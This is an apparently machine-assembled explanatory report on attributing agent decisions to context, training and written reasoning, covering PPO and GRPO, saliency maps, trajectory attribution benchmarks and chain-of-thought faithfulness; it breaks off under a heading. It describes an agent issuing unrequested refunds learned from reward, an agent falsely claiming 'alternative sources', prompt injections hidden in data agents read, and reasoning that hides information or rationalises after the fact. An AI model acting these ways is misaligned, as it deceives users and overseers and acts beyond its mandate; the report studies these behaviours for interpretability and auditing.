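# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement-learning and language-model agents, and what data-influence methods can show

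## What does it mean to explain an agent's decision?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. In a language-model agent, the actions are chosen by a large language model, a neural network that produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query, a web search or a payment, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step. Explaining one of the agent's decisions means identifying what caused it. The cause may lie in the model's input text, in the computation inside the network, or in the training that shaped the network's behavior.

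An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed; here the policy is the neural network. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $a_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t)$, meaning that the action at step $t$ comes from a policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ (the network's numerical weights), given the history $H_t$. A trajectory is the ordered record of what a deployed agent read, wrote and did in one task. Components are the units of a trajectory, such as a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a reasoning step.

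Qian and colleagues also describe an agent that issues a refund when a customer has asked only for an update on a delayed shipment. The customer may well be pleased, and no error message appears, so methods that search failed runs for the faulty step would not detect the problem. They attribute the refund to an entry in the agent's memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks, which recorded that refunds had earned high scores. They use the case as an illustration, and it is not among the eight trajectories on which they tested their method. The further details below are hypothetical.

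### How a language-model agent is made

Training runs in stages, and any of them can affect later behaviour. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar.

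The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them, still by predicting the next token. For an agent, the examples can be whole trajectories that include tool calls. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes this fine-tuning as imitating trajectories that another policy generated, whereas in reinforcement learning the model acts in an environment and learns from the results.

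In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. The reward can come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained on human comparisons between answers, or from a program that checks the result. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose programmatic checks because noise in a reward model could swamp the training signal. Developers of customer-service agents rarely have that choice, since no program can verify that a reply was appropriate. They may rely on customer ratings instead, which may be higher when the agent grants a refund.

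Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples, about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and only about ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For DeepSeek R1, he puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since, and the order of training stages has become less regular. Several of the 2026 recipes he describes train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distil them into one student model. Such a student might issue refunds because one of its teachers learned to do so from rollouts the student never produced. An agent can also pick up a habit before both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *MidTool* (2026) describes a recipe that introduces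 tool use in a "mid-training" stage right after pretraining, with reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments as an optional last step.

### One PPO update and one GRPO update

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the older of the two algorithms that matter here. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out a loop. The current policy, held fixed for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, produces a batch of rollouts. Each action in them then receives an advantage: how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, a learned predictor of the reward still to come. Finally the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to increase

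$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the policy's input, $a_t$ is the action (for a language model, one token), $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. If the probability of an action with negative advantage instead rises to 0.13 during the update, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which pushes the probability back down.

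After several passes over the batch, the new policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and fresh rollouts replace the old ones. Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot-control tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

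For a language model the value function is expensive, because it is typically another network about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without it. The old policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

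$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is the question about the delayed shipment, the group has four rollouts, and the reward is 1 if a simulated customer ends the chat satisfied and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issued a refund | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Reported the delivery status | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
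| 3 | Reported the status and apologised | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Asked for the order number | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing the fourth column by 0.433 gives the advantages in the last column, which replace $A_t$ in the same clipped expression. Because each rollout has one reward, every token of rollout 1 has an advantage of +1.73, including those in the greeting and the refund call. The update also makes the two replies that answered the customer's question less probable.

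A rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group, so the same recorded refund can shift the policy a lot or not at all. If rollout 3 had also satisfied the customer, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5 and the refund's advantage would drop to +1. If all four rollouts had scored 1, the numerators and the standard deviation would all be zero. The small constant that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes in its account of GRPO would keep the division defined, but every advantage would be zero and the rewards would not change the policy.

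The original version of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, though settings vary between projects. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 outputs per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04. *ToolAnchor* (2026), which trains a tool-using agent, uses 16 rollouts per prompt of up to 100 turns each, no penalty, and a clip range of 0.20 downwards and 0.28 upwards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the move from single answers to agents as a change in what the trajectory contains, with the GRPO update itself unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for agents, and *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) uses it for robot manipulation, after fine-tuning on a teacher's successful episodes.

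*DeepSeekMath* writes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a common form. The update from each training text is a step in the direction that makes the text more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, people select the texts and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the policy being trained generates the texts, and the coefficient depends mainly on the advantage, so it can be negative.

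### Three questions inside "why did it do that?"

A manager who asks why the agent refunded the customer could be asking which part of the agent's context led to the refund. The answer would be the memory entry about refunds that scored well. One way to test this is to replay the conversation up to the decision a hundred times with the entry and a hundred times without it. If the agent gave 80 refunds with the entry and 5 without it, that would be evidence that the entry influenced the decision. Scoring parts of the context by their effect on a decision is called input attribution, and for agents the parts are the components of a trajectory.

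An engineer might instead want to know which internal computation produced the action. The answer might be a set of internal features that respond to reports of past success and raise the probability of repeating whatever succeeded. A researcher could check this by suppressing those features and seeing whether the refunds stop. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, addresses this kind of question. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *From Features to Actions* that the field's methods still concentrate on a single inference step. It is a large field of its own, and this report covers the other two questions, about context and about training.

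The training question is what experience made the agent likely to act this way. The answer might be a few hundred rollouts in which refunds satisfied simulated customers, or a batch of fine-tuning dialogues written by generous staff. The direct check is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining takes so much compute that much of the work on training-data attribution relies on influence functions, which estimate the result instead.

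The context and training answers are easy to confuse in the refund case because both may involve records of refunds that scored well. The memory entry is text that anyone with access to the store can delete, which may change the agent's next reply. The rollouts have already altered the parameters, so deleting their files won't change the agent until someone retrains it. Both answers can be true at once, since a memory of high scores will prompt a refund only if the policy is disposed to repeat what scored well. Deleting the memory removes this trigger but leaves the disposition in place.

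The disposition also may not have begun in reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the model more accurate when its answer was chosen by majority vote over many samples, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The paper interprets this to mean that training made correct answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability. If that holds for agents, the rollouts may explain why refunds became common, while the idea of an unrequested refund came from text the model was trained on earlier. However, this evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Lambert also expects the view that post-training draws out what a base model already contains to fit light training better than the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

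Research on explaining reinforcement learning predates language-model agents and divides the subject differently from the questions above. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed taxonomy. It sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. It also reports an earlier scheme by Milani and colleagues that is closer to the questions above, with one category for the features of a situation that affect a decision and another that includes the past experiences behind a behaviour. For language-model agents, Chaduvula and colleagues ask why the agent took this action *now*, relative to the alternatives open to it. "Why a refund and not a status report?" is usefully narrower than "why a refund?", because the customer's message explains why the agent did something about the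 shipment but not why it chose to refund the money.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the agent, when asked, writes that the customer seemed upset and that a refund was a gesture of goodwill. A supervisor would accept this explanation, but it may be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

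Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell by inspection how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They argue that usefulness cannot establish it either, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output. The worst case they describe is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend.

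Intervention can establish what caused a decision, because an explanation that names a cause should predict what happens when that cause changes. The goodwill explanation implies that a calm customer will get a status report. If calm customers get refunds too, and the refunds stop once the memory entry is removed, the goodwill explanation is wrong and the memory explanation still fits the results. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version of this test, called erasure, for explanations that rank parts of an input. Removing the highest-ranked parts should change the decision, and removing the lowest-ranked parts should not.

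Erasure can mislead when causes overlap. If two memory entries are each enough to trigger the refund, the agent will still issue it when either one is deleted, so a tester who deletes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ranking the parts also assumes that each contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They expect every explanation method to fail some tests of this kind, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must be wrong on some inputs. They argue for assessing degrees of faithfulness, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. For the refund agent, such a claim would be that deleting the memory entry lowers this version of the model's refund rate by roughly a stated amount on questions about delayed shipments.

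Claims about an agent's training take much more work to test than claims about its context. Researchers can test a claim about context by editing the trajectory and rerunning the model enough times to average out sampling randomness. Testing a claim about training requires repeating the training run without the suspected data, and in reinforcement learning the altered policy would then produce different rollouts.

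## How far can a decision be traced to what the agent observed?

Input attribution is older than language-model agents. Researchers used it to explain how neural networks classify images before they applied it to reinforcement-learning agents that play video games or control machines. For these agents, the observation is an image or a set of sensor readings, and an action is a single choice such as "move left". Games are a good place to check whether such an explanation is true, because an experimenter can rearrange the scene and see how the agent responds.

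### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map over the agent's input image that shows which regions most affect the network's output. Perturbation saliency blurs one small patch of the screen, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this for every patch. Jacobian saliency uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Object saliency covers a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour and measures how much the output changes.

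In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good player opens a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top rows. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows a saliency map that is bright around such a tunnel, and finds that the brightness depends on where the tunnel is on the screen. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as an observer would naturally infer from the map, the bright region should have followed the tunnel wherever it went.

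These tests changed the state of the game, using a version of the Atari games built for such experiments. Saliency-map methods change pixels instead, and blurring a patch or removing an object can produce an image that the game would never display. The network's output on such an image may reveal little about normal play.

Two further tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent collected different amounts of reward under each change, usually because it died earlier, but the pattern of the score's saliency over time changed little. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but gave almost no indication of which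 changes would hurt the agent's performance. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

The other Amidar test checked whether enemies became more salient as they approached, as they seemed to in the saliency maps. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak for all five enemies, positive for some and negative for others. When the experimenters moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, so the pattern people had seen in the maps was not there.

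Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour instead of only describing where the map was bright, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Their own experiments cover one training algorithm and two games, so they do not establish how often such interpretations are wrong. They do justify the paper's recommendation to treat a saliency map as a source of hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by intervention.

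### Actions chosen for their later consequences

A saliency map that passed every such test would still leave out part of the answer. The network computes its action from the current input, so the input and the parameters together determine what it does. But training shaped those parameters according to rewards that arrived later. Many agents represent this with a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with its policy $\pi$:

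$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant rewards less weight. Suppose a warehouse robot slows down at an empty crossing. During training, forklifts sometimes came out of the side aisle, and the collisions lowered the Q-value of crossing at full speed. A heat map over the camera image can highlight the crossing, but it can't show the forklifts that explain the action, because none are in the image.

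*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) raises a related objection to explanations that list the features relevant to a single action. It argues that people who ask about an agent's behaviour generally want to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Reward decomposition provides some of that information. The designer splits the reward into types that people can understand, $R=\sum_c R_c$, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. Because expectations add, these values sum to the total Q-value, $Q^{\pi}=\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}$. A reward difference explanation then compares two actions type by type. Saulières describes one that compares two robot speeds across four reward types. The following numbers are hypothetical.

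| Reward type | Q-value, slow | Q-value, fast | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Delivery time | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Battery use | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Wear | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −12 | −15.5 | +3.5 |

Slowing down scores 3.5 points higher overall, even though it loses 4 points on delivery time. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the 6-point advantage on collisions is enough, because it exceeds the 4-point loss. An engineer who finds the robot too slow now knows to check its estimate of collision risk. The method is limited because someone must choose the reward types before training begins, and because the table contains the agent's estimates, which may be wrong about the warehouse.

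Such a table can also help distinguish an aim from a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a counterfactual test: an agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the warehouse, if driving fast carried the same low collision penalty as driving slowly, the slow option would lose its 6-point advantage and score below the fast one, so avoiding collisions passes the test. If driving fast instead used as little battery as driving slowly, the slow option would still lead by 2.5 points, so saving battery was a side effect. The paper also applies the test to a robot surgeon whose patient dies in the operation. Withholding surgery would be no more attractive to the robot if the patient were certain to die without it, so the robot did not intend the death.

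Other methods describe the future the agent expected, without assigning it a reward. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) recovers the chain of events an agent expected to follow from an action, with a mathematical guarantee that these expectations agree with its Q-values. Its blackjack example compares a well-trained agent with one that learned from a small, fixed set of past experience, showing the final outcomes each expected from taking another card. Because the expectations come from training, they can differ from what happens in play, and the difference helps a developer find what the agent failed to learn.

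Counterfactual states show how an observation would have to differ for the agent to act differently. Atrey and colleagues cite work by Olson and others (2019) that uses a generative network to produce altered Atari screens of this kind. For the robot, this might be an image in which a mirror shows an empty side aisle, and to which the robot responds by keeping its speed. That would be more specific than a bright patch over the crossing, because it shows a condition under which the decision changes. The altered image has to be one that the robot could encounter, or the objection to blurred pixels applies again.

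Reward decomposition is hard to apply to language-model agents. GRPO trains no value function, so there are no Q-values to split, and the reward is often one number for the whole task. But language models make input attribution easier, because they assign a probability to any text given any preceding text. A researcher can edit the history and compute the new probability of the recorded action.

### Scoring the components of a trajectory

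Incremental attribution reveals the trajectory to the model one component at a time. Qian and colleagues, who posed the refund case, define it as follows. Let $a_T$ be the action to explain and $C_1,\dots,C_n$ the components before it. Then

$$\psi_i=\log p(a_T\mid C_1,\dots,C_i),\qquad g_i=\psi_i-\psi_{i-1}$$

The score $g_i$ is the gain in the action's log-likelihood when component $i$ appears. If a tool result raises the action's probability from 1% to 20%, its gain is $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. The gains sum to $\psi_n-\psi_1$ because the intermediate terms cancel, so the method divides the whole rise in log-likelihood after the first component among the later ones.

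Leave-one-out attribution starts from the complete history and deletes one component. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, average the change over the tokens of the action $y$:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y\mid \tau)-\log p(y\mid \tau\setminus c_i)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the history before the action and $\tau\setminus c_i$ is the same history without component $c_i$. A high score means the action becomes much less likely when the component is removed.

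Both calculations keep the agent's later steps as they were. Suppose an agent reads an email containing a malicious instruction, writes a plan to follow it, and then acts. Deleting the email leaves the plan in the history, and the plan alone may keep the action likely. Leave-one-out would then give the email a low score, even though the agent would not have written the plan without it. To measure the email's full effect, a researcher would have to delete it and rerun the agent from that point many times.

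A component can be a long document, so Qian and colleagues add a second stage that scores the sentences within the highest-scoring components. For a sentence $s$ and the history $C$ up to and including its component,

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s)=\log p(a_T\mid C)-\log p(a_T\mid C\setminus s),\qquad \mathrm{Hold}(s)=\log p(a_T\mid s)-\log p(a_T\mid C)$$

Drop measures whether the sentence is necessary, and Hold measures whether it is sufficient by itself. The final score is their sum. The $\log p(a_T\mid C)$ terms cancel, leaving $\log p(a_T\mid s)-\log p(a_T\mid C\setminus s)$, which compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

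Qian and colleagues applied both stages to eight trajectories produced by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence described earning $800 with it. In another, an agent could not find a report the user had named, claimed to have found "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual anyway. The highest-scoring component was the user's description of the report, which suggests that the agent based the manual on the request.

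They also compared sentence scores with human judgement. Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The top-scoring sentence under Drop plus Hold was among these 94% of the time, against 81% for leave-one-out. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the gap may be only two items. Agreement with annotators is also evidence only that the scores are plausible to people, not that they are faithful to how the agent chose its action.

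### When two components carry the same information

Agent trajectories often contain redundant information, because agents check facts twice and repeat what they have read. Suppose an agent is told to book a garden for Saturday if the weather will be dry and a hall otherwise. It queries two weather services, both forecast rain, and it books the hall. In this example, the probability that the agent books the hall is 10% after the request alone and 90% once it has either forecast or both.

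| Component | Incremental gain | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 | ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 |
| Second forecast | ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 | ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 |

Leave-one-out gives both forecasts a score of zero, so it misses the cause, as it would with two overlapping memory entries in the refund case. (The table omits the division by the action's length, which would not change a zero.) Incremental attribution gives all the credit to whichever forecast was queried first. Deleting both forecasts together gives a drop of 2.20, which shows that the information mattered and that either source could have supplied it.

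One remedy is to average a component's gain over all possible orders, as the Shapley value from cooperative game theory does. Two forecasts have two possible orders, and each forecast receives 2.20 in one and 0 in the other, so each averages 1.10. ContextCite, a method that Qian and colleagues use as a baseline, deletes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. An ordinary least-squares fit to all four combinations of the two forecasts would also give each of them 1.10. These methods take more computation because the number of combinations doubles with every added component, so only a sample of them can be tested for a long trajectory.

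The Hold score also helps. Suppose the booking has a probability of 2% given only the sentence "rain on Saturday", and 0.01% given only an unrelated sentence about wind speed. Removing either sentence leaves the probability at 90%, so Drop is zero for both. Drop plus Hold is −3.8 for the rain sentence and −9.1 for the wind sentence, so the rain sentence correctly ranks first.

### How often the scores find the annotated cause

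These methods had no common test across different kinds of behaviour until August 2026, when Chen and colleagues at Huawei assembled one from 1,351 trajectories. They scored the two methods on 1,349 of them. The trajectories came from AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in data that the agent reads, and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, another set of agent security tests. Each trajectory has a label identifying the one earlier component that was the main cause of the behaviour, which is a step in the user's task, an unsafe action, or a refusal. A tool call and its reply count as one component.

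The table gives the share of trajectories in which each method ranked the labelled cause first. "Adjacent" means the cause came immediately before the behaviour, and "earlier" means it came two or more steps before. The adjacent and earlier figures in the bottom row are calculated from the published rates and counts.

| Behaviour | Number | Incremental: all | Adjacent | Earlier | Leave-one-out: all | Adjacent | Earlier |
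|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | 409 | 62% | 100% | 47% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 41% | 30% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 18% | 13% | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 45% | 32% | 54% | 92% | 30% |

Leave-one-out has the better overall result, but its lead comes entirely from cases where the cause is adjacent, meaning the last component before the behaviour. For earlier causes, both methods are right in about three cases out of ten. The cause was adjacent in 511 of the 1,349 trajectories, so always choosing the last component would have scored 38%, one point more than incremental attribution. For refusals, it would have scored 50%, against 15% for incremental attribution. The perfect results for adjacent task actions mean little, because in those 117 cases only the system instructions and the user's request came before the action.

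The better method also differed between task actions (incremental attribution) and refusals (leave-one-out). All the task actions came from AgentDojo and all the refusals from Agent3Sigma, so the difference could be due to the data source. But leave-one-out was also better for AgentDojo's unsafe actions, by 60% to 35%, so the type of behaviour seems to matter too. A likely reason is that the cause of a task action is usually the user's request, which arrives early. Revealing the request sharply raises the action's likelihood, but deleting it later has little effect because the agent's subsequent steps already make the task clear. When incremental attribution misidentified the cause of a refusal, it often still ranked the true cause near the top. When the cause was adjacent, the average of one divided by its rank was 0.55, about what one would expect if the cause usually ranked second when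 it did not rank first.

Some of the unsafe trajectories also have labels for the steps between cause and action. An attack chain contains the steps that spread the attacker's influence, and an execution chain contains the steps the agent took to carry out the unsafe behaviour. On the AgentDojo trajectories, leave-one-out placed 80% of the execution steps among its top three components but only 23% of the attack steps. The other two sources showed the same imbalance. We would expect this with a frozen history, because the agent's own preparations keep the action likely after the attacker's text is removed. An investigator who relied on leave-one-out would tend to find the steps that carried out the unsafe behaviour but miss how the attacker influenced the agent.

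These percentages measure agreement with labels, which are themselves judgements of cause made with the help of a language model. A method could therefore disagree with a label and be right. The paper's list of contributions mentions human review, but its account of validation describes only automatic rule checks and a second pass by a language model. Nobody removed the labelled component and reran the agent to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories allow other plausible explanations. They do not name the model that computed the likelihoods, which matters because a score from one model may not describe another model's decision.

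### Diagnosis from the trace

Another approach is to search the trace, the log of what the agent did, for signs of what went wrong, instead of using scores. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this with feature attribution in February 2026. They used two standard attribution tools, SHAP, which divides a prediction among its input features by Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one input. Attribution worked well on an ordinary classification task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. For a simple word-count classifier, the ranking of influential words stayed much the same when the input changed slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.61.

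They then collected traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. A language model, GPT-5, read each trace without knowing whether the agent had succeeded and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or keeping a consistent record of the situation. In the airline tasks, 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones contained an inconsistent record. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. The abstract reports this as a 49% reduction, which is relative; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points.

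To apply SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one per rule, and trained a small statistical model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked agreement with the user's intent first, then consistency of the record, then correct use of tools. They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to accompany failure but cannot find where a particular run went wrong. The experiment's design made that conclusion almost inevitable, because they applied SHAP only to the small model, whose inputs contained no information about individual steps, and not to the agent's own choices. The experiment is therefore not evidence against incremental or leave-one-out scores, which do operate on steps.

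The marks in the trace-based results are correlated with failure, but they may not explain it, because a confused record could be a consequence of a run that was already going badly. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more tool calls make more recoverable mistakes. The counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 28 successes in the airline tasks, but the rates in its rule-by-rule analysis imply 31. The web tasks produced only two successes, too few to compare with the failures. Still, a developer can check a trace reader's statements against the log, for instance that the agent misrecorded the passenger's booking at a particular step.

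### Asking about one aspect of an action

All the scores so far assume that an action has one explanation. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (September 2026) point out that a single tool call can contain several decisions. When an airline agent cancels a reservation, the choice to cancel may depend on company policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. An auditor who asks why the agent was allowed to cancel needs a different part of the history from one who asks where the number came from. Their method therefore takes the auditor's question as an input, along with the history and the action.

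The method is meant for cases in which the auditor has the log but no access to the agent's model. A small open model reads the history in its place. From the question, the method builds an alternative action that lacks the feature in question, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number. It then measures how strongly the small model prefers the real action to the alternative, and takes the gradient of that preference with respect to each token of the history. Writing $a_i$ for the size of the gradient at token $i$, the token's weight is

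$$w_i=a_i\,\exp\!\big(R_i/\tau\big)$$

where $R_i$ is the similarity between the token and the main words of the question, and $\tau$ here is a constant that sets how much the similarity counts. The score of a step is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of their number, which stops long steps from winning by length alone. All this takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the small model. Leave-one-out needed 41 forward passes on average.

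Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1. The questions concerned the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the effects of an earlier failure, or the source of unsafe behaviour. With three small models, the method ranked the labelled source first for 38%, 57% and 54% of questions. With the same models, leave-one-out did so for 45%, 32% and 34%, and incremental attribution for 26%, 0.1% and 7%. The two older methods had no access to the question, so they could not give different answers to different questions about the same action. The range from 26% to 0.1% still shows how much incremental scores can depend on the model that computes them.

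To test whether the question mattered, the researchers kept the trajectory and action fixed and changed only the question. On a scale where 1 means the right source always came first, the score was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one, and 0.36 with a question about something else. Combining the three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, raised the share of correct sources to 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole log, reached 60%.

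Accuracy varied widely between types of question. For policy questions, the combined system found the source 86% of the time and Claude 54%. For questions about where a value came from, the figures were 37% and 68%. In nearly three-quarters of its errors on those questions, the combined system chose a later mention of the value. In one case, a customer-service agent retrieved a ZIP code from an order history and reused it several steps later, and the system identified the reuse as the source. Gradients and word similarity both respond to the presence of the information, but neither indicates when it first appeared.

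Human reviewers checked the labels in this benchmark, and at least one reviewer questioned the source in 246 of the 1,396 items (17.6%). In each case, the researchers found that the alternative source was also plausible, and the reviewers then agreed on one answer. Some items were therefore ambiguous even after the question had narrowed the target.

Liu and colleagues state that they trace the basis of an action in the visible record and do not claim to identify causes inside the acting model. One of their results shows why this qualification is needed. On a separate set of actions by Qwen3.5-9B, they compared how accurately that model and others located the labelled sources when reading the log. Two versions of IBM's Granite model were more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B, even though they were much less likely to choose the same actions. A model can therefore find where a ZIP code entered the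 record and still predict poorly what the agent would have done without it.

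## Does the agent's written reasoning explain its decision?

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. In this text, called a chain of thought, an agent might go over the customer's complaint and compare a refund with a status report before making a tool call. Writing a chain of thought improves performance on many reasoning tasks, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to produce long ones. Users often see only the final answer.

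A chain of thought may leave out what determined the agent's action, even though the same network writes it, in plain language, before acting. Unlike an account given afterwards, the reasoning can help cause the action, because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it produces the next ones. But if the memory entry had already made a refund likely before the agent started writing, a paragraph about goodwill would be plausible and unfaithful.

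### Three faults and three tests

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful and a test for each.

| Fault | In the refund case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation: the model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | The memory entry settles the refund, and the agent writes about goodwill | Insert a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
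| Scaffolding: the model needs the extra computation that writing gives it, but the words do not describe that computation | The agent needs a long text to compare its options, whatever the text is about | Cut or corrupt the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes |
| Steganography: the wording carries hidden information | The choice between two synonyms encodes the decision | Paraphrase the reasoning, and see whether performance drops |

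A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the results also depend on the task. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### Hints that change the answer

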